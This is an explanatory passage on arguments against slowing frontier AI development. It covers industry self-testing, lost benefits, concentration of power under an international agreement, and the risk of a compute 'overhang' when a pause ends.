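Some opponents see no need for a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied this in September, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can test its own products and hold them back. President Donald Trump, whose government the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories had addressed, vowed that month never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

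Others accept the danger but worry about the downsides of a slowdown. Fist and Khan say it could delay benefits such as new cures and abundant robotic labour. They also fear that a frightened public would push politicians into crude measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would hold back useful applications along with risky research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about growth also counts against delay, if a longer takeoff means more years of exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

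Carlsmith favours being able to slow down, but his main worry about doing so is who would gain power. An international agreement strong enough to stop every developer might put AI under the control of very few people, and a badly designed one might give authoritarian governments the lead. He thinks these dangers could sometimes outweigh the benefits of slowing down, even while a serious risk of misalignment remains. He also argues against safety advocates giving up technical work to campaign only for restraint, because a pause is only worthwhile if that work gets done.

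He is also concerned about an "overhang", in which progress builds up during a slowdown and then reaches society all at once. Under Gan's assumptions, developers would have 16 times as much computing power after a two-year pause as when they stopped, and research at the same level of capability would go four times as fast. If growth is safe only below a certain speed, such a restart could exceed it even though the original pace did not, so the agreement would also need to limit the speed of the restart.
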